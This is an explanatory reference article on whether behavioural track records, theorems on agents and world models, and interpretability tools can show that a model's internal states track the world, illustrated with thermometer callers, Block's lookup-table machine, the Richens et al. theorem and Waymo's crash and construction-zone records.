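# Can behavioural track records or interpretability tools verify that a model's internal states track the world?

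## What it means for an internal state to track the world

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and systems that describe photographs, turns an input into an answer through internal states, which are patterns of numbers called activations. Some of these patterns may track the world. One might vary with the colour of a car in a photograph, another with the latitude of a city mentioned in a question. But people have written a great deal about cars and cities, and a network can often give the right answer by reproducing what such answers usually contain. Researchers have tried to tell these two cases apart with mathematical theorems, long performance records, controlled experiments and interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal states directly.

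Suppose two people call a radio station every July afternoon to report the local temperature. One reads a thermometer. The other has no thermometer and always gives the seasonal average, 24 degrees. On an ordinary day the thermometer also reads about 24, so a listener would have trouble telling which caller had checked. When a freak cold front lowers the temperature to 9 degrees, the caller with the thermometer says 9 and the other still says 24.

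The caller with the thermometer tracks the temperature. A system tracks a feature of the world when it has an internal state that follows that feature, through the input that carries it, and guides what the system does. The state is a belief in the caller and a pattern of activations in a network. The caller with the seasonal average is a mimic, meaning that he gives the reports that usually accompany a state of the world but has no internal state that follows it in the case at hand. A mimic need not be lying or even ignorant. The average comes from decades of thermometer readings, so it is informative about July, but it does not depend on the temperature this afternoon.

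Four tests separate tracking from mimicry, and each can catch a failure that the others miss.

- Covariation: the internal state changes when the feature of the world changes. Over a whole year the reciting caller passes a weak version of this test, because the seasonal average rises in summer and falls in winter along with the real temperature.
- Separation: the state follows the world, not the usual report, in cases where the two differ. Here only the cold day supplies such a case.
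- Route: the state comes from the present input that carries the information, not from expectations alone. Someone who had read an accurate forecast the night before would also say 9, and would pass the separation test without looking at any instrument.
- Use: the system's behaviour depends on the state. A caller could glance at the thermometer, register the 9, and still read out 24 from a card.

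The checklist is original to this reference, but its parts come from the philosophy of representation, which studies what makes one thing (a word, a map, a brain state) stand for another. Each verdict applies to a particular feature. For example, the reciting caller fails for today's temperature but passes for the date.

### From input to activations to answer

A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The phrase "statistical relationship" might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship" (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using stored weights, and the resulting numbers are that layer's activations.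 At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. A vision-language model also converts images into vectors.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1. One unit in the first layer computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace a negative result with zero. Both activations are 0 if the two inputs match, and one of them is 1 if the inputs differ. The pair of activations therefore records whether x₁ and x₂ match, although neither activation does so alone. Another pair of units treats x₃ and x₄ in the same way, and the rest of the network checks whether the two pairs agree. The later layers receive only these activations, not the inputs. A researcher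 who knows where to look can therefore read off whether the inputs match, or overwrite the activations and change the final answer.

People chose the weights in that example. The largest language models have more than 10¹¹ weights, and training sets their values. In the main phase, pre-training, the training program gives the model a stretch of human text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights so that this token becomes more probable in that context.

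Pre-training checks a model's predictions only against what people write, not against the world, so it does not detect when the likeliest continuation of a sentence is false. Williams gives an imaginary example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, the news gets little publicity, and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital. That answer is now false, but it still correctly predicts what people write, since most people go on writing "Warsaw".

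Training on captions has a similar bias. The target is the sentence somebody wrote under a picture, and captions for kitchens are predictable. A network gets the same credit for mentioning a kettle whether it detected the kettle or guessed from the general look of the kitchen. Even without captions, a network can learn the wrong feature. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant in their dataset, so the network learned to track rulers and treat them as a sign of cancer. To test whether a network is tracking rulers or disease, a tester would need photographs of harmless lesions next to rulers.

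Most chatbots go through a further phase of training. Human reviewers compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. Reviewers often judge whether an answer is true, so on Williams's analysis both the truth of an answer and its frequency in text help shape the model. But the influence of truth in this phase depends on the reviewers' opinions, so a falsehood that they all believe gets the same reward as a fact.

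### Three accounts of representation

An internal pattern might vary with a feature of the world by accident or as a by-product of something else. Philosophers disagree about what more it takes for the pattern to represent that feature. The disagreement matters in practice because each account requires different evidence.

The informational account goes back to Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

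P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for what the receiver already knows. Let k include the date. A reading of 9 on a working thermometer makes it certain that the temperature is 9 degrees, and the date alone did not. But anyone who knows the date can look up the seasonal average, so hearing a caller recite it leaves every probability where it was. The recital carries no information about the afternoon. For a network, the account asks for evidence that an activation adds something about the scene beyond what the wording of the question gives away. Researchers look for such evidence with probes, small classifiers that they train to predict facts from activations.

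Under Dretske's definition, a state has to guarantee the presence of a feature, so it can never be wrong about that feature. Suppose some activation appears for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. Then it does not carry the information that a dog is present, even when one is, and what looks like a mistake becomes a correct report of "dog or fox at dusk". Dretske responded that a state acquires, through learning, the function of indicating one thing in particular, and errs when it fails in that function. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that this appeal to learning still does not make error possible. Another critic, Ruth Millikan, attacked the idea that some set of special conditions fixes what a state is about. These cannot be the statistically normal conditions, because normal causes are too varied. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give the example of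 a red face, which may be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment.

Millikan's own account begins with functions. A heart thumps and pumps blood, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, so pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that theories of this kind usually take the function of a mental state to be whatever natural selection or a similar process selected it for, and many of them count learning as such a process. Millikan adds a distinction between the producer of a signal and its consumer. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates it with a monkey's alarm call. The monkeys who hear the call are its consumers, and their behaviour determines what it means, because the call represents the circumstance in which their response would suit their survival. This makes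 error easy to explain. Prey animals may raise many false alarms for each real predator, because missing one could be fatal, but the alarm still represents predators.

A researcher who accepts this account needs the training history as well as the trained network, because the evidence has to show that a state survived training because it carried the information in question. Accuracy is weak evidence either way, since a state can have the function of tracking something and do it badly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an extreme case, a "Swamp LLM", which is an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. The two models would give the same answers and have the same activations, yet on their view the untrained model's states would, at least at first, refer to nothing. No behavioural test or interpretability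 tool could tell the models apart, because they differ only in their history. The four tests concern only what a state follows and does now, so both models would get the same results.

Accounts of structural correspondence compare the relations among many internal states with relations in the world. The standard example is a set of cells in the rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections, so the relations among the cells match the relations among the places. In some models of route-planning, the rat's brain uses this inner map to find the shortest way to a goal.

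Correspondences are easy to find, however. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2014): neurons might differ slightly in colour, and some mapping might match their shades to a relation among things in the person's surroundings. Nobody would conclude that the shades represent that relation, since nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. So the system has to exploit the correspondence, which Williams divides into two requirements. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, similarly supports the first requirement, arguing that structural representation requires computations that act directly on the relations. The second requirement rules out matches that play no part in success.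 Distances among patterns in a frog's brain might mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

It is hard to tell whether a language model's internal states track the world or only the statistics of words. Words for similar colours tend to turn up in similar sentences, so a model whose states mirror those statistics will also mirror some of the structure of the colours. Williams proposes testing cases where the statistics and the world disagree. "Australia" probably occurs near "Sydney" more often than near the real capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often near "Lagos" than near Abuja. An experimenter could adjust the geometry of one layer during processing, first to fit the true pairs of countries and capitals more closely and then to fit the common word pairs, and see which adjustment improves the model's output more.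 Better output means more probable continuations if the model has had only pre-training, and truer answers if reviewers' judgements of truth have shaped it. Such an edit to an internal state is called an intervention, and here it applies the separation test to a whole structure.

AI researchers often call an internal structure of this sort a world model, but they use the term loosely. Mitchell reports a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that uses the solar system as an example. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which shows where the planets are, followed by an orrery, a mechanical model that also shows where they will be. The highest is a simulator, which can work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A network could track a planet's position without having anything as rich as a simulator.

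### Whether text can carry the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. Its replies about coconuts seem sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller hold that a language model is in the same position.

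Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to give itself away if someone asked, for instance, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, and they drop that part of the story. In their version, the castaways may never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. This makes the sceptical argument stronger in one respect, because it no longer depends on the octopus failing at anything. The dispute is then about whether a causal chain that runs through other people's words is enough to connect a state with the world.

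Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal states can be connected to the world through text, because what people write depends partly on how things are. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes how things and events shape what people do, which shapes their language and, in turn, the training data. Training then shapes the model's parameters and, through them, its hidden states. Humans rely on such chains all the time. Few people have ever been near enriched uranium, but they can still make statements about it.

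Besides a causal chain, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that training selected the state because it carried the information. They find this most clearly in the training phase where reviewers reward factual accuracy. More tentatively, they argue that pre-training can also select such states in limited domains. There are vastly more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network needs far fewer resources to predict a text if it encodes the situation behind it than if it memorises sentences. The pressure to predict well would then favour states that track the situation. This is a reason to expect tracking in some domains, but it doesn't show where training has produced it.

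Others are not persuaded. Williams objects that people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, future or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that the relevant question is how representations connect to things in the world, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

The reply is more convincing for some facts than for others. Millions of sentences reflect the standing fact that Paris is the capital of France, so training can leave a trace of it in the weights. Today's temperature and the contents of a photograph taken this morning are in no training set, so the chain has to run through the present input. A text-only model can track such facts indirectly, for example if the user types in a thermometer reading. Without the reading, the weights can supply at best something like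 the seasonal average. What the weights hold about standing facts can also become outdated, as the Kraków case shows, because the weights stop changing when training stops.

### Sensory mimics

In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, imagines three people who each lack a sense and receive words in its place. Bob is deaf and wears glasses that transcribe speech and describe other sounds in writing. He converses normally, remarks on a noisy motorbike, and tells people they needn't raise their voices. Alice is blind, and her glasses describe the scene in her ear, so she can greet a friend and ask about a new hairdo. Charlene cannot feel pain, but a sensor suit reports at once where she is injured and how badly, and she cries out as anyone would. All three can do this without lying. Schubert concludes that outward behaviour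 cannot show which sensory experiences a person has, and that one has to look inside. Glasses similar to Bob's, which caption speech and warn of alarms or car horns, are already on sale.

Bob is a mimic only when he talks about the sensations of hearing, and he passes all four tests for tracking the motorbike. The caption appears because the microphones picked up the engine, a bus would have produced a different caption, and he acts on what he reads. But suppose the microphones fail and the glasses keep displaying captions for the sounds that are usual on that street at that hour. Bob would make much the same remarks as before, and most of them would be correct, but he would no longer be tracking anything in the street. An observer could listen to him for weeks without noticing the fault, and would need an unusual sound or an inspection of the wiring to find it.

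Whether an internal state tracks the world is a separate question from whether the system is conscious. Schubert, whose subject is consciousness, suggests that experience requires a close integration of verbal or symbolic information with the sensory patterns it comes from, and that engineers could build capable machines with or without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, restating their argument on the Brains Blog, a philosophy site, say explicitly that a system can have states with content and still have no mind, understanding or consciousness. Tracking is a modest property that doesn't require understanding. A thermostat has it because the state of its sensor follows the temperature of the room and switches the heating on and off. Wolfgang Stegemann objects in a comment on the post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, which is true but doesn't count against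 tracking.

People with blindsight, a condition usually caused by damage to the visual cortex, show the same separation. Some of them can slip a card into a slanted slot when asked to try, while insisting that they cannot see the slot.

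## What theorems say about inferring a world model from behaviour

A behavioural track record covers only a sample of the inputs a system could receive. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even knowing a system's response to every possible input would not show whether it is intelligent, because that depends partly on the processing behind the responses. A theorem from 2025 seems to conflict with this. If an agent is good enough at reaching complicated goals, an outsider can work out from its choices alone how its environment behaves.

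### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's example uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a large team of programmers who record on tape all the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. They might choose the replies by working out what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further message, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far. It therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type during the hour. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess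 against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

The same method would work for a robot. Block supposes that its eyes deliver grids of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. The number of possible sequences of grids in an hour is finite, so a table could list a suitable movement for each one. Such a robot would react to a car in the road, but no single internal state would stand for the car. Each of the many sequences with a car in them would have its own entry, and the entries would have nothing in common inside the machine except that somebody had written a suitable response in each.

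Block himself considers the objection that nobody could build the table. He starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to short messages made mostly of the 10,000 most common words and still gets a table with about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom.

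Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts this but asks for less than logical proof. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange of questions and answers that gives the questioner overwhelming statistical confidence, though not certainty. Shieber argues that the Turing test can work like this, given very weak assumptions about which machines could physically exist. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculated the longest test that a memorising machine could pass while obeying the laws of physics. According to the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that test would last no more than a few seconds. Every extra second of conversation multiplies the number of entries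 the machine must store, so a bigger machine gains almost no time.

This rules out the complete table, but mimicry doesn't need one. The caller who recites the seasonal average needs only one number for each day of the year. Block also suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. McDermott replies that nobody has found a short list of tricks that would shrink the table much and still pass a serious test. If he is right, a system that copes with a very wide range of inputs must have compressed what it learned into something more general than a list. The argument from size doesn't show what the system learned in that more general form, or whether it tracks the world.

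McDermott also objects that the table need not come from a team of scriptwriters. An engineer could start with a program that models a human mind and apply mechanical rules that trade computation for storage until only a table was left. McDermott concludes that it is no longer obvious that the table lacks whatever mental states the program had. Whether or not that is right, the conversion preserves every answer, and therefore everything that anyone could work out from the answers. The 2025 theorem is about this kind of information.

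### Recovering a probability from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that reliably reaches a wide range of multi-step goals must have a world model. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that an intelligent agent could simply react to its surroundings without building an inner copy of them, because the world is its own best model. The paper defines a world model as the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for each s, a and s′. For the solar system, such a model would describe how the planets move but not where they are tonight.

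Their environments have finitely many states and at least two actions, the transition probabilities never change, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent's policy takes the history so far and a goal, and returns the next action. A goal may be a single condition, such as eventually reaching a certain state, a sequence of conditions, or a choice between sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For example, if a maintenance robot's goal is either to carry out a five-step repair or to find an engineer and raise the alarm, the goal has depth 5 because the repair is the longer sequence.

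The failure rate, d, compares the agent with the best possible agent. (The paper writes it as δ.) An agent has a failure rate of at most d if, for every goal up to depth n,

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − d) × highest probability that any policy could achieve.

If the best policy would deal with the broken machine 80 per cent of the time, a robot with d = 0.1 must do so at least 72 per cent of the time. This condition does not require the agent to plan, be rational or have any particular design.

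The proof relies on giving the agent goals it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and observing which way it chooses. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate with probability 0.3, and an outsider wants to learn that probability without touching the lever. The outsider tells the robot to press either a green or a red button, then pull the lever ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed green and the gate opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the gate opens more than k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it is aiming for.

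The chance of at most two openings in ten pulls is about 38 per cent, and of at most three about 65 per cent. A robot that always takes the better half will therefore press red when k is 2 and green when k is 3. The outsider raises k from zero, sees the switch at 3, and estimates the probability as 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at 3, because at both values of k the worse half is less than nine-tenths as likely to succeed as the better one. When the two halves are closer than that, the robot may take either, and the estimate becomes less precise.

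Richens and colleagues show that the estimate P̂ always satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

Each pull adds two steps to the goal, one for getting back to the lever and one for the outcome. The button adds one more, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. The same procedure works for every transition, and the estimates together form a model of the whole environment.

### How accurate the model has to be

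With d = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.24 for goals of depth 11, which is very loose because it allows any estimate from 0.26 to 0.74. For goals of depth 101, it falls to about 0.07. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (d = 0.9) satisfies the same bound of 0.07 if its goals go to depth 901.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.01 and n is 101, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. In the lever example, a goal of depth 101 allows 50 pulls, and if the gate opens once in a hundred pulls, the chance that it never opens is about 61 per cent. The better bet is "no openings", and a robot for which the gate never opens would make the same bet. Reducing the bound to a tenth of P would require goals with a depth of about 22,000. So an agent can perform close to the best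 possible and still treat a rare event as impossible. This matters for telling tracking from mimicry, because the cases that separate them, like the cold day in July, are often rare.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Deeper goals helped much less than experience did. For the least experienced agents, going from depth 10 to depth 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because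 the procedure cannot recover what an agent never learned.

The agents also failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the average error was still low. This suggests that the procedure works under weaker conditions than the proof assumes. But these agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. Only the proof supports the claim that an agent without a built-in model must also acquire one.

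### Older theorems

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a similar-sounding result, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that this "good regulator" theorem does not prove that successful control requires an inner model, although people often cite it as proof. It shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby count that policy as the model, so a regulator that took the same action in every state would qualify, even though nobody could learn anything about the environment from it. The 2025 theorem does better because its procedure produces a set of numbers that predict what the environment will do.

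Decision theorists have proved other results, called representation theorems. Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if it had beliefs and were maximising the expected value of its outcomes. But these beliefs are a way of describing the behaviour and need not be true. Richens and colleagues observe that one can fit a world model and values even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment, which ties the recovered probabilities to the facts.

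### Immediate goals, chance and hidden states

The theorem does not cover some agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals it must achieve on its next step without its policy giving any information about the size of any transition probability. Suppose one switch turns on a lamp 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent of the time. The agent should use the better switch, and it should do the same if the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. It needs to know which switch is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. A system that answers one question about one photograph is even further from the theorem's conditions, because its answer does not change the scene or lead to a later step.

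The original proof also assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. If the agent may randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. The probabilities of the two halves of an either-or goal add up to 1, so an agent that chose between them by tossing a coin would always succeed half the time. That is at least half of the best possible rate, yet the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the environment. When the failure rate is below one half, the proof still holds but gives a looser bound. With d = 0.1, P = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

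Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, one might offer the robot a choice between the gate opening on the next pull and the gate staying shut for the next three. These outcomes are equally likely if the gate opens on about 32 per cent of pulls, so a robot that always picks the likelier one reveals whether the probability of opening is above or below 32 per cent. With a series of such choices, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general bound in the original theorem.

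The theorem also holds when states are hidden, even if they all look the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof do not require the agent to navigate. If it wanders at random for long enough, it will reach the lever as often as necessary, and there is no penalty for being slow. The only decision that matters is which button to press at the start, and for that the agent needs the odds. It can even achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to the true states, not to its observations. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed counted. It does fail if the goals refer only to observations, because an agent can then be optimal without encoding any transition probabilities when all states look alike.

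An agent in the dark therefore has a world model in the theorem's sense, but no internal state that tracks its current position. In the original version, the agent knows where it is only because Richens and colleagues assume that it sees the true state. Neither theorem shows that an agent can work out the current state of the world from incomplete or misleading input, which a system has to do when it describes a photograph.

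### What the agent has to be good at, and what that leaves open

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Because the proof places no conditions on an agent's design, it also covers a lookup table. A table that listed a good first move for every either-or goal would encode the transition probabilities just as a planner does, and the outsider could recover them in the same way. The theorem is therefore compatible with Block's argument, since the right kind of behaviour guarantees that the information is there but not that it takes any particular form.

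In a neural network, the activations determine each action, so Richens and colleagues infer that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because the probability 0.3 comes from comparing the robot's choices for k = 2 and k = 3, and each choice alone only selects a button. The network might never have a pattern of activations that represents 0.3 while it pursues any one goal. To apply the use test, a researcher has to find such a pattern. Intervention experiments try to find one, but Richens and colleagues warn that using them to prove that a world model exists risks circular reasoning.

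The transition probabilities also leave out some of the causal structure. Suppose an environment has two features that change together at every step. The same probabilities may fit whether the first causes the second or the second causes the first, and an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which is true. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent does need a causal model if it has to adapt to a large enough range of changes in the environment itself, rather than just to new goals.

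Competence is the hardest condition to check in practice. The failure rate has to hold for a whole family of goals, including ones nobody would set, such as pulling a lever 50 times and having a gate open no more than 17 times. The proof needs only a small part of that family for each transition, but even the toy environment has 2,000 transitions, counting each combination of state, action and next state.

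A tester would also have to know how well the best possible agent would do. Near the point where the robot switches buttons, the two halves of the goal are about equally likely, and even a perfect agent succeeds only about half the time. A robot that succeeds half the time may be perfect, or it may be missing a policy that would nearly always work. To find out, the tester needs the probability that the procedure was meant to estimate. Richens and colleagues could calculate failure rates in their experiment because they had generated the environment.

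Richens and colleagues also consider a version of the theorem that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, rather than that it succeeds in the real world. The procedure then recovers the agent's model, which may be wrong. This suggests a more practical use for the method, which is to compare the probabilities recovered from the agent's choices with the same probabilities measured in the environment. A close match across many transitions would be good evidence that the policy encodes facts about how the environment works. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because an agent can know its environment well and plan badly. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, a probe might then find knowledge that the choices do not reveal.

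Ordinary performance records don't come close to meeting these conditions. The theorem concerns how an agent would choose across a designed set of goals, whereas a deployed system's record consists of successes and failures on whatever tasks its users bring.

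## What long records of deployed systems can show

A driverless taxi operator can cite hundreds of millions of miles, and a chatbot maker can cite more answers than anyone could read. To support the claim that a system's internal states track the world, such records must include cases in which a system that only mimics tracking would have done worse. Ten such cases may be enough, even though a thousand others may add nothing.

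### How much a correct answer counts

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record favours one explanation over another. Here it is

P(record | the system tracks the feature) / P(record | the system is a mimic).

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model's internal states track the world by this ratio gives the odds a person should hold after seeing the record. If the cases are independent, the ratio for the whole record is the product of the ratios for the individual cases.

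Suppose one caller reads the temperature from a thermometer and another recites the seasonal average. On a thousand ordinary July afternoons, both say 24 and both are right. Either caller would have given the same answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for each afternoon and for all thousand together. Now suppose that on ten unusual afternoons a listener asks whether it is warmer or cooler than usual. The caller without a thermometer has to guess and is right half the time. If a caller with a perfect thermometer would always be right, ten correct answers have a likelihood ratio of 1/(1/2)¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the thermometer. A listener who began with odds of 100 to 1 against the thermometer should now put them at about 10 to 1 in favour.

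If a thermometer is right 95 per cent of the time and a mimic guesses correctly half the time, ten correct answers give a likelihood ratio of about 613 in favour of the thermometer. Nine correct answers and one error reduce it to about 32. The ratio also depends on the mimic. If the mimic is a caller who has read an accurate forecast, ten correct answers are no evidence for the thermometer.

### What a clean record rules out

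A record without failures also puts an upper limit on how often the system fails. Suppose it fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in N cases is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N. So after N cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a thousand afternoons without a failure, the limit is about 0.3 per cent.

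Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles without a human driver by June 2026, with no crashes that caused serious injury or death. By the rule of three, the true rate of such crashes could be as high as about 0.045 per million miles. The comparison rate for human drivers is 0.15, which would mean about ten such crashes over the same distance. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers do in Los Angeles.

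The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles, and none of the cities in it gets appreciable snowfall. Another 67 million miles on the same streets would halve the limit for those streets but would provide no evidence about driving in a blizzard.

### Driverless cars and closed freeways

Across all cities, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police.

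These percentages compare the cars with human drivers, who also track the traffic around them. A test of tracking should instead compare them with a mimic, such as a car that steers by what usually happens at each junction at that hour. The mimic would hit something almost at once, because pedestrians and other cars are in different places every time. Ordinary streets therefore supply separating cases all day, unlike ordinary July afternoons. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with about 93. Even a car with twice the human crash rate would have to be tracking most of what was near it.

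Some of the tracking may happen outside the car, though. Waymo's software can request information from a remote worker in challenging or uncommon situations. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says there are many "human components behind the scenes" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A tracker and a mimic are most likely to differ in uncommon situations, so remote workers may be helping in the cases that would otherwise reveal the most about the software.

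Roadworks on freeways turned out to be such a situation. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes at least 13 cases in which the company's cars entered freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past signs marking a closed ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars in June. Sataua reports that on 5 November three more cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

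The recall report gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. In the first case, no internal state tracks the closure, so the car fails the covariation test. In the second, such a state may exist, but it has too little influence on the steering, which is a failure of use. Someone watching the car drive between cones could not tell which cause was responsible. Waymo's remedy addressed both causes and included operational changes to keep cars out of pre-planned construction zones. If these changes work by giving the cars a list of closures, a car could avoid every zone on the list without being able to recognise a cone.

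The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May, and three at one place in November. Cars running the same software at the same closure are not independent trials, so a hundred cars passing one well-marked site would be much weaker evidence than one car passing each of a hundred sites. To show that the cars enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without an entry, and nobody can tell from total mileage how many closures the cars have encountered.

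Reimer also points out that the software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them by release would leave too few for reliable statistics. The pooled figure is a fair estimate of the service's effect on safety so far, but some of those miles were driven by software that is no longer in use.

### Long software tasks

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of a competent newcomer to a project. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving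 rapidly* that public models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

A model repairing an unfamiliar program has to read the files, change something, run the program and respond to any errors. The usual next step will often be wrong for this particular program. If, for example, a task has 20 points where the model must depart from the usual step, and a mimic has an even chance of choosing correctly at each, the mimic would finish about one attempt in a million. If a tracker would finish half its attempts, a single success is about 500,000 times as likely from a tracker as from a mimic. Real models can also correct a mistake after a failed test, but they do so by responding to the test result, which is itself a form of tracking.

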